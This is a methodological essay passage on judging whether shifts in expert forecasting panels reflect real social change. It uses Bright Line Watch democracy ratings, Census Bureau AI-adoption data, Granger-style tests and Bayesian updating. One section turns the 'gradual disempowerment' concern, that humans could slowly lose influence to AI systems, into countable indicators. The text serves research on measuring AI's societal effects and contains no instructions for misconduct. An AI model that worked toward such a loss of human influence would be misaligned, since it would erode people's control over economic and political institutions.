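*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) uses earlier waves to look for signs of bias. Frequent participants were no more pessimistic than infrequent ones. In October 2022, experts who never used Twitter rated US democracy 65, those who used it without regularly posting about democracy rated it 68, and those who posted about democracy every week rated it 66. Political scientists whom V-Dem had invited to score countries gave higher ratings than the others for 12 of 13 countries. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues concede that comparisons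 within the profession can't reveal a shift that affected the whole profession.

To tell whether panel drift reflects gradual social change, the researcher needs evidence outside the ratings, and an AI panel could copy several of Bright Line Watch's methods for getting it. One is to have the same experts who rate democracy also forecast specific events. According to Dartmouth's *Bright Line Watch Stands Sentry on Democracy* (2025), the experts expected bad events more often than they happened, but their combined forecasts were remarkably accurate after a correction for this pessimism. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* adds that the experts who rated democracy lowest were also the most pessimistic and least accurate forecasters. Because forecasts can be checked against events and ratings can't, an expert's forecasts can show whether she tends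 to be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

The organisation has also asked experts to rate imaginary countries. They gave a hypothetical illiberal democracy 47 and a strong one 93. If experts rate the same imaginary country again in a later wave and give it a lower score, their standards have changed, because the description is the same. An AI panel could rate a fixed description of a society in which, say, software makes most hiring and lending decisions and people can appeal them.

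Asking people to rate the past again is less reliable, because later events can change how they remember it. In July 2026, Democrats in the public sample rated US democracy in 2017 at 63, though Democrats surveyed at the time had rated it 56. They rated US democracy in 2024 at 52, compared with 62 at the time.

### Replacing "loss of human influence" with things to count

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover, as these systems need human participation less. Asking a panel "Will humans have lost significant influence by 2040?" would raise the same problems as asking it to rate democracy. Panelists would disagree about what counts as losing significant influence, and their standards could drift with the news.

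Vague questions also encourage what *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* calls the "warning-signs fallacy". Most people with throat cancer have a persistent cough, but a persistent cough usually has another cause. Likewise, a society losing control to AI would probably hand many decisions to software, but so would many societies that weren't losing control.

It is better to choose a few indicators for each part of the concern and keep them for decades:

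| Concern | Indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The economy needs fewer workers | Employees' share of national income | Moves with the business cycle and with self-employment |
| Firms hand tasks to AI | Share of firms using AI | One chatbot subscription can count as use |
| Governments answer less to citizens | How often ruling parties lose elections | Misses pressure on courts and the press |
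| AI strengthens fraud | Losses reported to the FBI | Rises when more victims report |

Each indicator also moves for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researcher needs several whose errors have different causes. For institutions, he can add a list of possible events drawn up in advance, so that nobody can later include only the ones that made headlines. Bright Line Watch, for example, tracks 37 threats to US democracy for 2025 and 2026, of which 11 had occurred by July 2026.

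In LEAP's ninth wave, experts forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian. The index provides a clear rule for settling this question about democracy. The count is now two, China and Russia. The median expert expects about the same in 2040, but gives a 25% chance of four or more if AI progress is rapid.

This question would detect a collapse but miss most gradual decline. The index runs from 0 to 10, and only countries scoring 4 or less count as authoritarian. According to *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows, report finds* (2026), the United States scored 7.65 for 2025, a record low. It could lose another three and a half points without changing the number of authoritarian countries. Asking for each country's score would detect smaller changes. But the index relies heavily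 on expert judgement, so a change in experts' mood could move both the forecasts and the index. Pairing the index with a count such as election turnover would help.

### A usable series and its change of question

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about their use of AI every two weeks since September 2023. At first it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from about 4% to about 10% in two years. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Eight months later, with the same wording, the share reached 22%.

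Someone who joined the two series would see AI use nearly double within weeks. The share also rose faster under the new question, by about 0.5 points a month compared with 0.25 under the old one, but the new question counts about 1.8 times as many firms. Multiplied by 1.8, the old pace is about 0.45 points a month, so adoption hardly accelerated. This adjustment is rough, since the extra firms may have adopted AI at a different speed. The researcher should treat the figures as two series, and panelists should forecast the newer one.

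### Do revisions predict the indicator?

If panelists are noticing a real change early, their revisions should help to predict what the indicator does next. Write yₜ for the indicator at wave t, and rₜ for the panel's latest average revision of its forecast for some fixed year. The researcher estimates

yₜ₊₁ − yₜ = a + b(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) + c·rₜ + eₜ

The term with b accounts for the indicator's own recent movement. Without it, a panel that just extended the latest figure, as the IEA's solar outlooks did, would look far-sighted whenever a trend continued. If c is clearly positive, the panel knew something that the indicator's past didn't show. Economists call this a Granger test. A c of zero is weaker evidence against the panel, because experts may be right about 2040 even if nothing moves next year. Factory productivity, for example, rose only decades after electric motors were introduced.

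A single indicator gives one data point per wave, so the test would take decades to detect a modest effect. The researcher can get more data points from each wave by asking for separate forecasts by industry, since the Census Bureau publishes AI use by sector. Comparing industries also removes the effect of any mood that raises all the forecasts equally.

Suppose experts raise their 2030 forecasts of AI use by 9 points for software firms, 5 for finance and 1 for construction. The average rise is 5, so the differences from it are +4, 0 and −4. Over the next year, AI use grows 3 points more than its past trend in software, 1 point more in finance and 1 point less in construction. The average is 1 point more, so the differences from it are +2, 0 and −2. Each extra point of revision went with half a point of extra growth, and general enthusiasm can't explain that. Three industries could show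 this pattern by chance, but 20 industries over several waves would be convincing.

The comparison has two limits. First, if enthusiasm about AI raises forecasts for software more than for construction, subtracting the average won't remove all of that effect. Second, a good result shows that experts know where AI is spreading fastest, but not that their overall forecast is right. They could rank every industry correctly and still expect twice as much change as occurs. The researcher therefore also needs to test the overall forecast, even though that takes longer.

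### How far drift should move a belief

Drift can be evidence of social change without proving it, and Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence is. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is already changing working life in a lasting way. She judges that the panel would drift upward with probability 0.6 if this were true, and with probability 0.3 if it were not, because mood or news about capabilities could also cause drift. Out of 100 such situations:

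- In 30 the change is real, and the panel drifts in 18 of them.
- In 70 it is not, and the panel drifts in 21 of them.

The panel drifts in 39 situations, and the change is real in 18 of those, so her belief should rise to 18/39, or 46%. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, 0.6/0.3 = 2. If she thought mood alone would produce drift half the time, the ratio would be 1.2 and her belief would rise only to 34%. If the placebo questions had stayed flat and she had therefore cut the 0.3 to 0.15, the ratio would be 4 and her belief would rise to 63%.

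She shouldn't apply the ratio again for every wave that moves the same way. Counting three waves as separate evidence would take her from 30% to 77%, but a mood that raises forecasts in one wave probably raises them in the next.

An indicator gives her a different kind of evidence. Suppose the probability that it would have departed from its old trend by now is 0.5 if the change is real and 0.1 if not. Her 46% estimate should rise to 81% if the indicator has departed from the trend, and fall to 32%, almost where she started, if it hasn't. All these probabilities are judgements, so she should write them down before she sees the results and check how much her conclusion depends on them.

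### Reading the results together

In the table, "indicator" means a measure of work or institutions such as those listed above, and "trend" means its own past path.

| Pattern of results | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Placebo questions move as much as AI questions, and the indicator stays on trend | A change of mood |
| Forecasts jump after a major release and fall back within a few waves | News salience or overreaction |
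| Panelists move toward a median they have seen, and the average doesn't move | Conformity, or little private information to share |
| The chance of rapid progress rises, but forecasts within each scenario don't | Experts learned about AI's capabilities, not its effects |
| Forecasts within scenarios rise, placebos stay flat, and the indicator stays on trend | A real change that is late or that the indicator misses, or a shared mistake |
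| Forecasts rise most for the industries where the indicator later grows most beyond its trend | Experts are noticing a real change early |
| The indicator leaves its trend, and forecasts follow a wave or two later | A real change that experts are slow to notice |
| Forecasts stay flat while the indicator leaves its trend | A change that experts are missing, or a fault in the indicator |

The democracy dispute has been in the situation described in the fifth row for years. A researcher can make that outcome less likely to persist by asking panel members, at the start, by what year the indicator should have left its trend if they are right. If most say 2029, and AI use, wages and employment are all still on their old paths in 2030, it becomes much harder to believe that the change is late. If members keep postponing the year, the researcher can test those revisions too.
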